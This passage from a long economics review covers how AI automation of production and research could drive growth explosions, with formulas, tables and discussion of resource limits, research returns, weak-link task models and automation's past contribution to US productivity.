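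If consumers readily switch their spending from other goods to information goods as these get cheaper, consumption growth rises towards the rate of productivity growth in the information sector but does not exceed it. Nordhaus finds that growth can rise without limit only through substitution in production, where information capital helps to produce more information capital.

### Adding land and energy

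Peretto and Seater (2007), in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*, state a general condition for lasting growth: technology must either increase the productivity of inputs that people cannot reproduce or eliminate the need for them. Full automation eliminates the need for labour, but production still takes up land and uses minerals and energy. Let W be a fixed supply of such resources, and let φ be the share of income that their owners receive:

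Y = A·K^(1−φ)·W^φ

This is the Solow model again, with resources in the place of labour and 1 − φ in the place of α, so the long-run growth rate g/(1 − α) becomes

g/φ.

With a g of 1 percent and a resource share of 5 percent, output eventually grows by 20 percent a year. When labour is the fixed input and capital's share is one third, the same g produces annual growth of 1.5 percent. The growth rate no longer rises without limit, so there is no growth explosion of either type, but at 20 percent a year the economy still doubles about every three and a half years.

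Growth takes a long time to reach 20 percent at ordinary saving rates. In the economy from the table above, if resources receive 5 percent of income, growth is 5.7 percent after 50 years, 9.3 percent after 100 and 15.5 percent after 200. If people saved half their output instead of a fifth, growth would start at 11.7 percent. A higher saving rate brings the economy near its eventual growth rate much sooner but does not change that rate.

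*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, objects that the AK model rests on a "knife edge". If capital's exponent is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns set in and growth returns to a finite rate. This is correct, and it rules out endless acceleration when g is constant. But growth could still be fast, since an exponent of 0.95 allows 20 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek call the loss of acceleration a technicality when the exponent is close to 1.

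In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson keeps his predictions conservative by assuming diminishing returns, with exponents on labour, computers and other capital that add up to 0.77. He also assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, growth is 4.3 percent a year while people do most of the work and 45 percent once machines replace them. Nearly all of this increase depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of only 4.3 percent a year (1 percent divided by 0.23), even with machines doing all the work.

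Holding the resource share constant means assuming that firms can always use more capital to make up for scarce resources. If resources are instead complements to everything else, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, output has a ceiling. With resources starting at 5 percent of income and technology fixed, unlimited capital could raise output at most 2.7-fold if the elasticity is 0.25, 20-fold if it is 0.5 and 160,000-fold if it is 0.8. As output nears the ceiling, the resource share rises towards 100 percent. Technology that gets more output from the same resources raises the ceiling, but output can then grow only as fast as that technology improves.

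### How soon physical limits would matter

Trammell and Korinek doubt that growth will reach a hard resource limit in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not rising appreciably, though it would be if resources were already holding back output. Humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are present throughout the crust in low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them. The income share is the weaker part of this argument because it reflects an economy that has grown by a few percent a year, with time to find new deposits and substitutes. It could rise quickly in an economy that doubled every few years.

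Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. They estimate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched incoming sunlight, and that built-up land could expand by roughly two orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that better mining could support a hundredfold rise in global energy use. If resource use rises in step with output, the time available depends mainly on the growth rate:

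| Growth of output | Years until 100-fold | Years until 1,000-fold | Years until 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 154 | 230 | 284 |
| 15 percent a year | 31 | 46 | 57 |
| 20 percent a year | 23 | 35 | 43 |
| Doubling every year | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The fivefold gap between the two estimates of available sunlight hardly matters, because it is little more than two doublings. Even the hundredfold limit leaves room for a period of very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that scarce inputs would prevent growth from reaching 30 percent a year. They start from a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck would intervene, based on how often past accelerations ran into one. They find the evidence on land, energy and capital somewhat ambiguous, and lower the figure for other reasons. If research also responds to investment, explosive growth requires an exponent of only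 about 0.68 on the inputs that people can accumulate, which is well below existing estimates. Even if resources hold back output, the switch from human to artificial workers could still produce explosive growth for some time.

The same arithmetic suggests that fast growth may not last long. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, warn that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3 to 15 percent a year, which would bring the limits of the Earth's energy supply within decades. AI used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so its growth rate will not determine total demand for some time. But their main point is that even a vast resource lasts for only a limited number of doublings at any constant growth rate, and this does not depend on the forecast. It is also compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's view, since a limit reached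 after 40 years does not prevent rapid growth in the first 20.

Output could grow for longer if each unit required fewer resources. Nordhaus notes that the energy needed per computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the first electronic computers, and he suggests that efficiency could in principle improve as fast as production grows. But computing is an unusually favourable example. Aghion and colleagues contrast it with power stations, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and faces a thermodynamic limit. Even in computing, total energy use has risen because demand has grown faster than efficiency. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) reports that Google's electricity consumption rose by more than 140 percent between 2021 and 2025.

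In Binder's input-output tables, mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth very little. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two, because power plants take a lot of capital to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's estimate, shows that no economy of this kind can grow faster than its slowest essential sector can reproduce its own capital.

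The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that growth could stay near 30 percent. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world lacks the resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times as much. Binder's finding about oil agrees with this, so the dispute is about how quickly an economy could switch to other resources. The think tank also compares artificial workers with Qatar's migrant workers, whose large numbers, it argues, reduce what each additional worker contributes. The comparison is weak because the AK model assumes that factories and equipment multiply along with the workers.

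Its argument about value is a bigger problem for forecasts based on physical output. Goods that become extremely plentiful lose most of their price, so a thousandfold increase in machinery could mean a much smaller increase in output at market prices. For the same reason, Binder does not convert his doubling times into GDP.

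## Growth when machines also do the research

In the AK economy, technology improved at a constant rate g no matter how much people invested. If machines can do the work of scientists and engineers, people can speed up technical progress by building more machines. This creates a feedback loop in which better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in capital, and some of that capital does research that improves technology further.

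Two equations describe the loop when population is constant, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

Y ∝ A·K^α

g ∝ A^(−β)·K^ξ

The exponent ξ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capital rises by 1 percent. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. If β is 2, a 1 percent rise in A lowers g by about 2 percent unless research inputs also rise. Aghion and colleagues interpret α and ξ as the shares of tasks that machines perform in production and in research.

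### How strong the feedback has to be

Suppose an invention raises A by 1 percent. As in the Solow model, capital eventually rises by 1/(1 − α) percent. The extra capital speeds up research, so A climbs further, until ideas have become hard enough to find to bring g back to its earlier rate. By then A has risen by another ξ/[(1 − α)β] percent. This number is the loop gain:

Γ = ξ/[(1 − α)β]

If Γ is 0.5, the first 1 percent leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If Γ is 1 or more, the later rounds never shrink and the total has no limit.

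Trammell and Korinek reach the same threshold by substitution. If capital stays proportional to output, then K ∝ A·K^α, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

g ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

The exponent equals β(Γ − 1). When it is positive, the growth rate rises as a power of A, and the blow-up equation gives a finite-time singularity.

When Γ is below 1 and population is constant, A keeps rising but g falls towards zero. If population instead grows at rate n and machines do all the research, technology eventually improves at the rate n·(ξ/β)/(1 − Γ). With α and ξ/β both at one third, Γ is 0.5 and technology improves at two thirds of the rate of population growth, compared with one third if humans did the research with the same returns. Automating research therefore doubles the long-run growth rate in this case without causing an explosion.

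When Γ is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate even with a constant population, and a higher saving rate raises growth permanently. But the slightest change in any exponent would make growth slow down or explode.

When Γ is above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen while people still do much of the work. For example, Γ is 2 when α, ξ and β are all one half. If ξ/β is one third, an explosion requires α to exceed two thirds. If machines do all the production as well, so that α is 1, any positive ξ is enough, and the AK economy's Type I explosion becomes a Type II explosion.

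Automating all research is not always enough to produce a singularity. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which it is enough, where people still make all the goods (α = 0) and progress is proportional to the capital used in research (ξ = 1). Γ then equals 1/β, so their result requires β to be below 1.

### A faulty proof and two correct ones

Trammell and Korinek's substitution gives the right threshold but does not prove it, because it assumes that capital stays proportional to output. When growth accelerates, capital falls behind output because investment takes time to accumulate.

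Aghion and colleagues stated the condition correctly in 2019, but their proof contained an error. They multiplied the growth rates of A and K and tried to show that the growth rate of the faster-growing variable rises at least as fast as that variable's level to the power (Γ − 1)/2. The last step of the algebra fails. When α, ξ and β all equal one half, capital grows faster than A, and its growth rate would have to rise at least as fast as K^(1/2), but it rises only as fast as K^(1/6).

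Philip Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) writes that he had always suspected there was a cleaner argument and thought the problem was an excellent test for AI models. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him a cleaner argument on 13 December 2025.

Its main idea is to replace K and A with variables that have no diminishing returns of their own. With positive constants b and c, the equations for capital and technology are

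dK/dt = b·A·K^α − δK

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·K^ξ.

Now define x = K^(1−α) and z = A^β. Differentiating them gives

dx/dt = (1−α)·b·z^q − (1−α)·δ·x, with q = 1/β

dz/dt = β·c·x^m, with m = ξ/(1−α).

Apart from depreciation, the growth of x now depends only on z, and the growth of z depends only on x. The product m·q is Γ.

Leave out depreciation for the moment and divide the equation for x by the equation for z. The result is x^m·dx ∝ z^q·dz. Integrating both sides shows that x^(m+1) becomes proportional to z^(q+1) once both are large. (ChatGPT reached the same relation by differentiating the equation for z again.) Substituting for x in the equation for z gives

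dz/dt ∝ z^(m(q+1)/(m+1)).

This is a power law, so z becomes infinite at a finite date if the exponent exceeds 1. That requires mq + m > m + 1, or mq > 1, which is the condition Γ > 1. If Γ is 1 or less, the exponent is at most 1 and z stays finite at every date. Depreciation does not change the threshold, because it removes a fixed percentage of capital each year, while new investment grows at an ever higher percentage rate and eventually far exceeds the loss.

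The proof also shows that growth accelerates more slowly than the substitution implies. With all three exponents at one half, g rises in proportion to A^0.25 near the singularity, whereas the substitution gives A^0.5. Suppose that technology starts out improving by 2 percent a year, capital initially grows in step with output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. The substitution then gives a blow-up after 100 years, but solving the two equations numerically gives one after about 150. In the numerical solution, output growth rises from 4 percent a year to 6 percent after 50 years and 12 percent after 100.

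### Whether steady progress needs ever more researchers

The loop gain depends on β, and growth theorists disagree about whether β is above zero. When people do the research, the corresponding equation is

g ∝ A^(−β)·R^λ,

where R is research effort and λ is the percentage by which 1 percent more effort speeds up progress. Researchers who duplicate one another's work bring λ below 1.

In a model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, growth is proportional to research effort, so β is 0 and λ is 1. But the number of researchers has multiplied over the past century while growth has not accelerated. Charles Jones responded in 1995 with what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which β is positive. The growth rate can then stay constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives

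g = (λ/β) × the growth rate of research effort.

Without automation, long-run growth in this model depends on a growing population.

Fully endogenous models, in which a constant population can sustain exponential growth, explain the same record differently. When the population grows, firms develop more kinds of products and spread the extra researchers among them, so research effort per product stays the same. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Charles Jones, tried to settle the question by showing that even individual products had needed growing research effort to keep improving. Trammell explains in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that this evidence is inconclusive because firms may abandon a product once it becomes hard to improve and replace it with one that has more room for improvement.

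Trammell also finds that in almost all of the fully endogenous models, an economy could produce unlimited output in very little time by quickly concentrating its research on fewer and fewer products. This is implausible, since any country, or even a single firm, could have tried it. Only Alwyn Young's 1998 model avoids the problem, because Young assumes that extra researchers working on the same product add very little.

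If Young is right, no research team, however large, can improve a product faster than some maximum rate. Growth would then be at most double-exponential, which is a Type I explosion, even if machines did all the production and research. Trammell guesses that most, but not all, of the decline in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find. The condition Γ > 1 therefore depends on the better supported of the two theories, but that theory is not settled.

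### Estimates of the returns to research

The semi-endogenous formula also lets economists measure the returns to research, λ/β, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. If machines take over all research and have the same returns as people, ξ equals λ, so this ratio also equals ξ/β.

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues estimated λ/β at about one third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses their figures, with research effort growing by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent. These growth rates determine only the ratio, so a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4 fits them exactly as well as a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.8. The ratio is enough to calculate Γ, but the speed of an explosion also depends on β.

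Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued in 2024 that counting researchers overstates the growth of research effort. As a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average ability of researchers has declined. Adjusting for this decline raises the ratio to about three fifths. Trammell and Korinek consider the higher figure relevant to AI, because a developer can run many copies of its best model instead of adding less able ones.

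The table shows the loop gain for both estimates, assuming that machines do all the research.

| Capital exponent in goods production (α) | Γ if research returns are 1/3 | Γ if research returns are 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 12 |

At today's α of about one third, neither estimate implies an explosion from automated research alone. But α would rise as machines took over production, and on Ekerdt and Wu's estimate it would need to exceed only two fifths to produce one.

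The last row describes full automation of production when natural resources earn 5 percent of income. These resources prevented a growth explosion when technology improved at a constant rate, but they no longer prevent one once research responds to capital. Growth still slows eventually if resources are complements to other inputs, but by Trammell and Korinek's condition, the slowdown begins only when the resource share exceeds ξ/β, which is a third of all income on the lower estimate.

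Research returns may differ between machines and people. Trammell and Korinek point out that a budget for human researchers can buy only separate brains that communicate slowly, while a budget for machines can buy larger, well-integrated systems. Machines may also be able to consider larger combinations of existing ideas. Both possibilities would raise Γ. But Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where better fishermen do not change how many fish there are. If few ideas remain, β rises as A advances, and a loop gain that starts above 1 can fall below it.

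Even without a singularity, automated research could greatly advance technology. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI software as efficient as the human brain would let the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if effective research effort grew fivefold each year for a decade, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, productivity would rise about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. But the fivefold growth is an assumption, and progress would slow again once research effort stopped growing so quickly.

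### Chips and software

Estimates of research returns are much higher for the technologies on which AI runs. Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while according to Trammell and Korinek the research workforce behind it has grown only one fifth as quickly. This gives returns of about 5. That figure is probably too high because it assumes that chip makers gain nothing from progress in other industries, such as materials and optics.

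Researchers measure software progress by how much less computation AI systems need to reach a given level of performance. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 review found that this requirement has roughly halved each year in many areas of AI. Since the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than software efficiency, the estimated returns are above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

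A ratio above 1 matters especially in software, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The loop can then continue without new factories or more economic output, so the condition does not depend on α. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else limited research, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

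The loop depends on efficiency as well as intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that more capable models raise the limit on what automated research can achieve but do not add to the number of researchers. With a fixed number of chips and no efficiency gains, the automated workforce stays constant and, in a semi-endogenous model, cannot sustain exponential growth.

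These software estimates are less reliable than the figure for the whole economy. They cover a short period, and they attribute all progress to researchers, although computing power for experiments was also growing rapidly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) doubt that the loop is self-sustaining yet. They estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from AI engineers imply a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, although that figure has been rising.

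### When several kinds of research feed one another

Better software makes chip designers more productive, better chips let more AI researchers run, and both increase the output that pays for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections as a network in which progress in one sector raises research productivity in others. The model includes technological feedback, which runs directly from one research sector to another, and economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

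Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, meaning the percentage effect of each step on the next, and then add the strengths of separate loops. Suppose machines do all software research but its returns are only 0.9, so software progress would slow down on its own. If machines also take over 5 percent of the tasks in chip research, which has returns of 5, this adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The total is 1.15, which is above 1, so growth is explosive. A sector with high research returns can therefore push the total above 1 even if people still do nearly all of its research.

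In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This date is much less reliable than the condition for a singularity, because it assumes that returns stay constant over an enormous range of technology. It also depends on how quickly chip research can respond, since new hardware takes years to manufacture and build. As in simpler models, a minimum time for each round of improvement would rule out a singularity. Davidson and colleagues also find that an explosion can still occur while there are tasks machines cannot do, if automation advances fast enough.

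### Limits on dividing up research

A λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many researchers there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, then install them, then test them. The tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

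Better tools raise this limit. An accurate computer simulation of a production line, for example, lets engineers test many changes at once. The effect on growth depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps pace with the research workforce, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology itself, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research can increase the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

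AI research has steps that extra hardware cannot remove. Many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish, and a million AI researchers need some way to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell acknowledges that machines should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of education, so automating research might raise the limit greatly. But identical researchers also share blind spots, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

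Trammell's argument weakens the use of past research returns as evidence for a singularity, since there have rarely been enough researchers to approach a limit on how much adding more can speed up progress. Almost no one has studied how quickly this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving different-sized teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period to find when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

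### Experiments, data and practical experience

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If software improves while the number of chips stays fixed, the automated workforce grows, but its experiments may have to wait for computing power. How much this limits progress depends on whether experiments must grow along with the leading AI models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion appears impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to those models. The constraint is much weaker if researchers can use small experiments to predict what works in large models. They can already make some predictions from very small experiments, but nobody has established how far this approach extends.

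Training a new leading model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its main training, or shorten it by using more efficient training methods. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much time either approach would save in an explosion.

A related objection is that technology improves partly through practical use. Trammell and Korinek discuss the possibility that research needs information from the wider economy, such as what goes wrong in a factory or how customers use a product. Even millions of brilliant virtual researchers would then run short of new information unless economic activity also increased. Recent AI progress offers some support for this, since it has relied heavily on text that people had already put online. Chan and colleagues note that after 2028, the supply of such text is on course to grow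 too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the results. AI research shares some of this advantage, because an AI agent can often test a change to a program quickly. Progress in biology depends more on slow and costly experiments. Learning by doing is therefore less of an obstacle to a software explosion than to an explosion across the whole economy. Where it does limit research, the limiting input grows with output, so the feedback must run through the production of goods. The relevant returns may then be closer to one third than to the values above 1 found for software. An explosion would remain possible if machines also did most of the production.

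### When new inventions quickly displace old ones

The limits above concern how fast research could go if people wanted it to, but in a market economy firms must also expect to profit from it. An inventor typically profits from an innovation until a competitor introduces something better, a process economists call creative destruction. The faster innovations arrive, the shorter the time each one earns profits. Near a singularity that time would approach zero, and firms would have no reason to pay for the next innovation.

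In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that require two steps. Machines can do the first, but the second needs people. Faster machines shorten the period during which a completed innovation earns profits, so people invest less in the second step, and automation can lower growth. Trammell and Korinek add that many models of creative destruction already assume that capital is the only input to research, yet do not predict explosive growth. In those models, the profits from innovation limit research more than the supply of researchers does.

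This objection depends on who owns the inventions and who pays for the research. A government can fund research without earning profits from it, and a company that uses each AI model to build the next keeps the benefit even if the older model soon becomes obsolete. Trammell also expects that AI researchers, unlike human ones, would not leave a leading company to found a competitor. Some growth models suggest that this would speed up technical progress considerably. Rival companies could still copy or surpass each other's inventions, so creative destruction would probably reduce private research spending most in industries with many competitors and little protection for new ideas.

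## Growth when some tasks still need people

Growth can accelerate without limit when machines do all the work of production or enough of the research. But making a product or an invention takes many different tasks, and machines may become extremely good at most of them while people still have to do the rest. Economists call an essential task that holds back total output a weak link. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) explains the idea using the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The economist Michael Kremer developed an "O-ring" model of economic development in 1993, partly in response to the accident.

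### Why unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around weak links. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever costs less. Different tasks are complements, with ε below 1. Earlier sections applied ε to capital and labour, but here it applies to tasks.

Suppose that production needs two equally important tasks, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, and that ε is 0.5. Total output is then

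Y = 2/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂).

With one unit of each task, total output Y is 1. With Y₂ still at 1, raising Y₁ to 10 raises Y to 1.82, and raising Y₁ to 1,000 raises Y to 1.998. Y can't exceed 2, however large Y₁ becomes. But if Y₂ fell to zero, Y would fall to zero too. Jones therefore argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, since a criminal with a powerful AI could do great harm by breaking one link, such as the financial system.

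The history of computing provides a test of this reasoning. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti also report that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its quantity rose, as a model with ε below 1 predicts.

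### How much perfect automation would add

The same model gives a formula for the gain from making machines infinitely productive at some tasks. Divide all tasks into a group that machines will do perfectly and a group that stays as it is. Output then satisfies

Y^((ε−1)/ε) = T₁ + T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are the weighted contributions of the two groups, each containing the group's output to the power (ε−1)/ε. If firms compete, each group's share of total cost equals its T divided by the sum. Let s be the cost share of the first group (in this section s is not the saving rate).

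With ε below 1 the exponent is negative, so T₁ shrinks to zero as the first group's output goes to infinity. Only T₂ remains, and it equals 1 − s of the original sum. Solving for Y gives

new output / old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(ε/(1−ε)).

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume that cognitive work earns half of labour income, or one third of GDP. The last column of the table shows a larger case, in which machines take over tasks that make up half of all costs.

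| Elasticity between tasks (ε) | Software (s = 2 percent): output multiplied by | Cognitive work (s = one third): output multiplied by | Half of all costs: output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |
| 1 | infinity | infinity | infinity |

At ε = 0.5, infinitely productive software raises output by about 2 percent, which is software's share of costs. At ε = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, perfect automation of all cognitive work raises output by 19 percent. The published version of Jones's essay also contains a 19 percent gain, according to Conversable Economist, but in that case AI replaces half of all inputs, which corresponds to ε = 0.2.

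These are one-time gains. If the 19 percent arrived over 20 years, annual growth would rise by about 0.9 percentage points and then return to its earlier rate. Forecasts for the next decade cover a similar range. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7 points.

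The formula probably understates the gain, because it holds fixed the number of workers and machines on every other task. If cognitive work is half of all labour, automating it would free as many workers as the remaining human tasks employ. If they all moved to those tasks and were equally productive there, the gain at ε = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19, and extra investment would add more. Still, 48 percent is about what 20 years of ordinary growth has added to American output per person.

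### Steady growth with almost everything automated

The analysis so far assumes a fixed set of automated tasks, but machines take over more tasks every year, and the tasks they already do become cheaper. The economist William Baumol described the second effect in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in a sector, as in farming and manufacturing, its prices fall and its share of GDP shrinks. Sectors where productivity rises slowly, including many services, take up a growing share of spending. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, overall growth increasingly depends on the sectors that are hardest to improve.

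Aghion and colleagues combine the two effects. Let m be the fraction of tasks that machines do. Firms spread capital evenly over these tasks and labour evenly over the rest. Their production function then treats the workforce as if it had a size of

L/(1 − m)^(1/(1−ε)).

As m rises, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks and get more done in each. When ε is 0.5, halving the number of human tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the number of workers. Automation has the opposite effect on capital, because firms spread their machines over more tasks, but this effect fades as m approaches 1.

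Now suppose that machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. The effective workforce grows at the constant rate x/(1 − ε), and the economy behaves like the Solow model with steady technical progress. Output per person eventually grows at

x/(1 − ε),

even if general technology, A, never improves. At ε = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 percent a year.

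Capital's share of income also settles down. In this model,

capital's share / labour's share = [m/(1−m)]^(1/ε) · (L/K)^((1−ε)/ε).

Automation raises the first term, and capital accumulation lowers the second. With ε at 0.5 and x at 1 percent, the first term and capital per worker both eventually grow by 2 percent a year, so the ratio stays constant. If people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and A equals 1, capital's share of income approaches 35 percent. After 300 years machines do 95 percent of all tasks, but workers still receive nearly two thirds of income because the few tasks left to them have become very expensive compared with everything else.

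This shows that near-complete automation is compatible with the Kaldor facts, but not that automation will proceed at that pace. Aghion and colleagues say that economists do not know enough about how automation happens to know whether it will. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu found in 2024 that growth can become balanced long before automation is nearly complete, because better machines lower capital's share while automation raises it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia model machines that learn tasks from data. When tasks are complements, automation in their model spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, and capital's share rises.

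### When automation outpaces capital accumulation

Automation can also run ahead of the supply of machines. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh made this race between automation and capital accumulation the centre of their 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In the simple model above, where one unit of capital replaces one worker, labour remains the scarcer input as long as

K/m > L/(1 − m).

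Aghion and colleagues point out that automating another task raises output only if the amount of capital available for each automated task exceeds the number of workers available for each human task.

With nine units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 90 percent of tasks. Suppose a breakthrough suddenly raises that share to 95 percent. There are then too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so firms keep people in some of them, and wages are no higher than the return on a machine. Labour becomes scarce again only when capital reaches 19 units per worker. Until then, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin, and the amount of capital limits growth, much as in the AK model.

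On the balanced path described earlier, the number of human tasks falls by 1 percent a year while capital per worker grows by 2 percent. This capital growth is enough to outweigh the effect of automation, so wages keep rising. Korinek and Suh conclude that wages can rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of more complex tasks that machines cannot yet do. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then, when a wave of automation makes labour too abundant.

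The same distinction applies within occupations. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones notes that there are more radiologists, at higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating most of their tasks can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

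### How much automation has contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to estimate what automation has done for the American economy since 1950. They begin with a surprising result. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. This gives

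productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

The baseline consists of people getting better at their tasks, plus everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or worse allocation of resources.

To measure these parts, they needed to know how quickly machines took over tasks, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and summarises sources. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in successive decades. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. These estimates imply that machines took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks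 each year. In computer manufacturing the rate was 4.2 percent.

Official data imply that the effective productivity of labour grew by 2.3 percent a year. By the formula from the previous model, automation at 1.7 percent a year contributes 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. Total productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This last figure is a lower bound. It relies on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

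In another counterfactual, machines keep improving but never take over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87 percent of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have become ever cheaper at a fixed set of tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42 percent.

The dating of automation is the weakest part of this exercise. Jones and Tonetti call it "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. In their robustness check, if tasks passed to machines at only half the estimated rate, the lower bound on the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline could account for nearly all productivity growth. The estimates have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points in a February 2026 talk, which Balsinde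 (2026) summarises in *Past Automation and Future AI*, and at 3.6 by the end of March.

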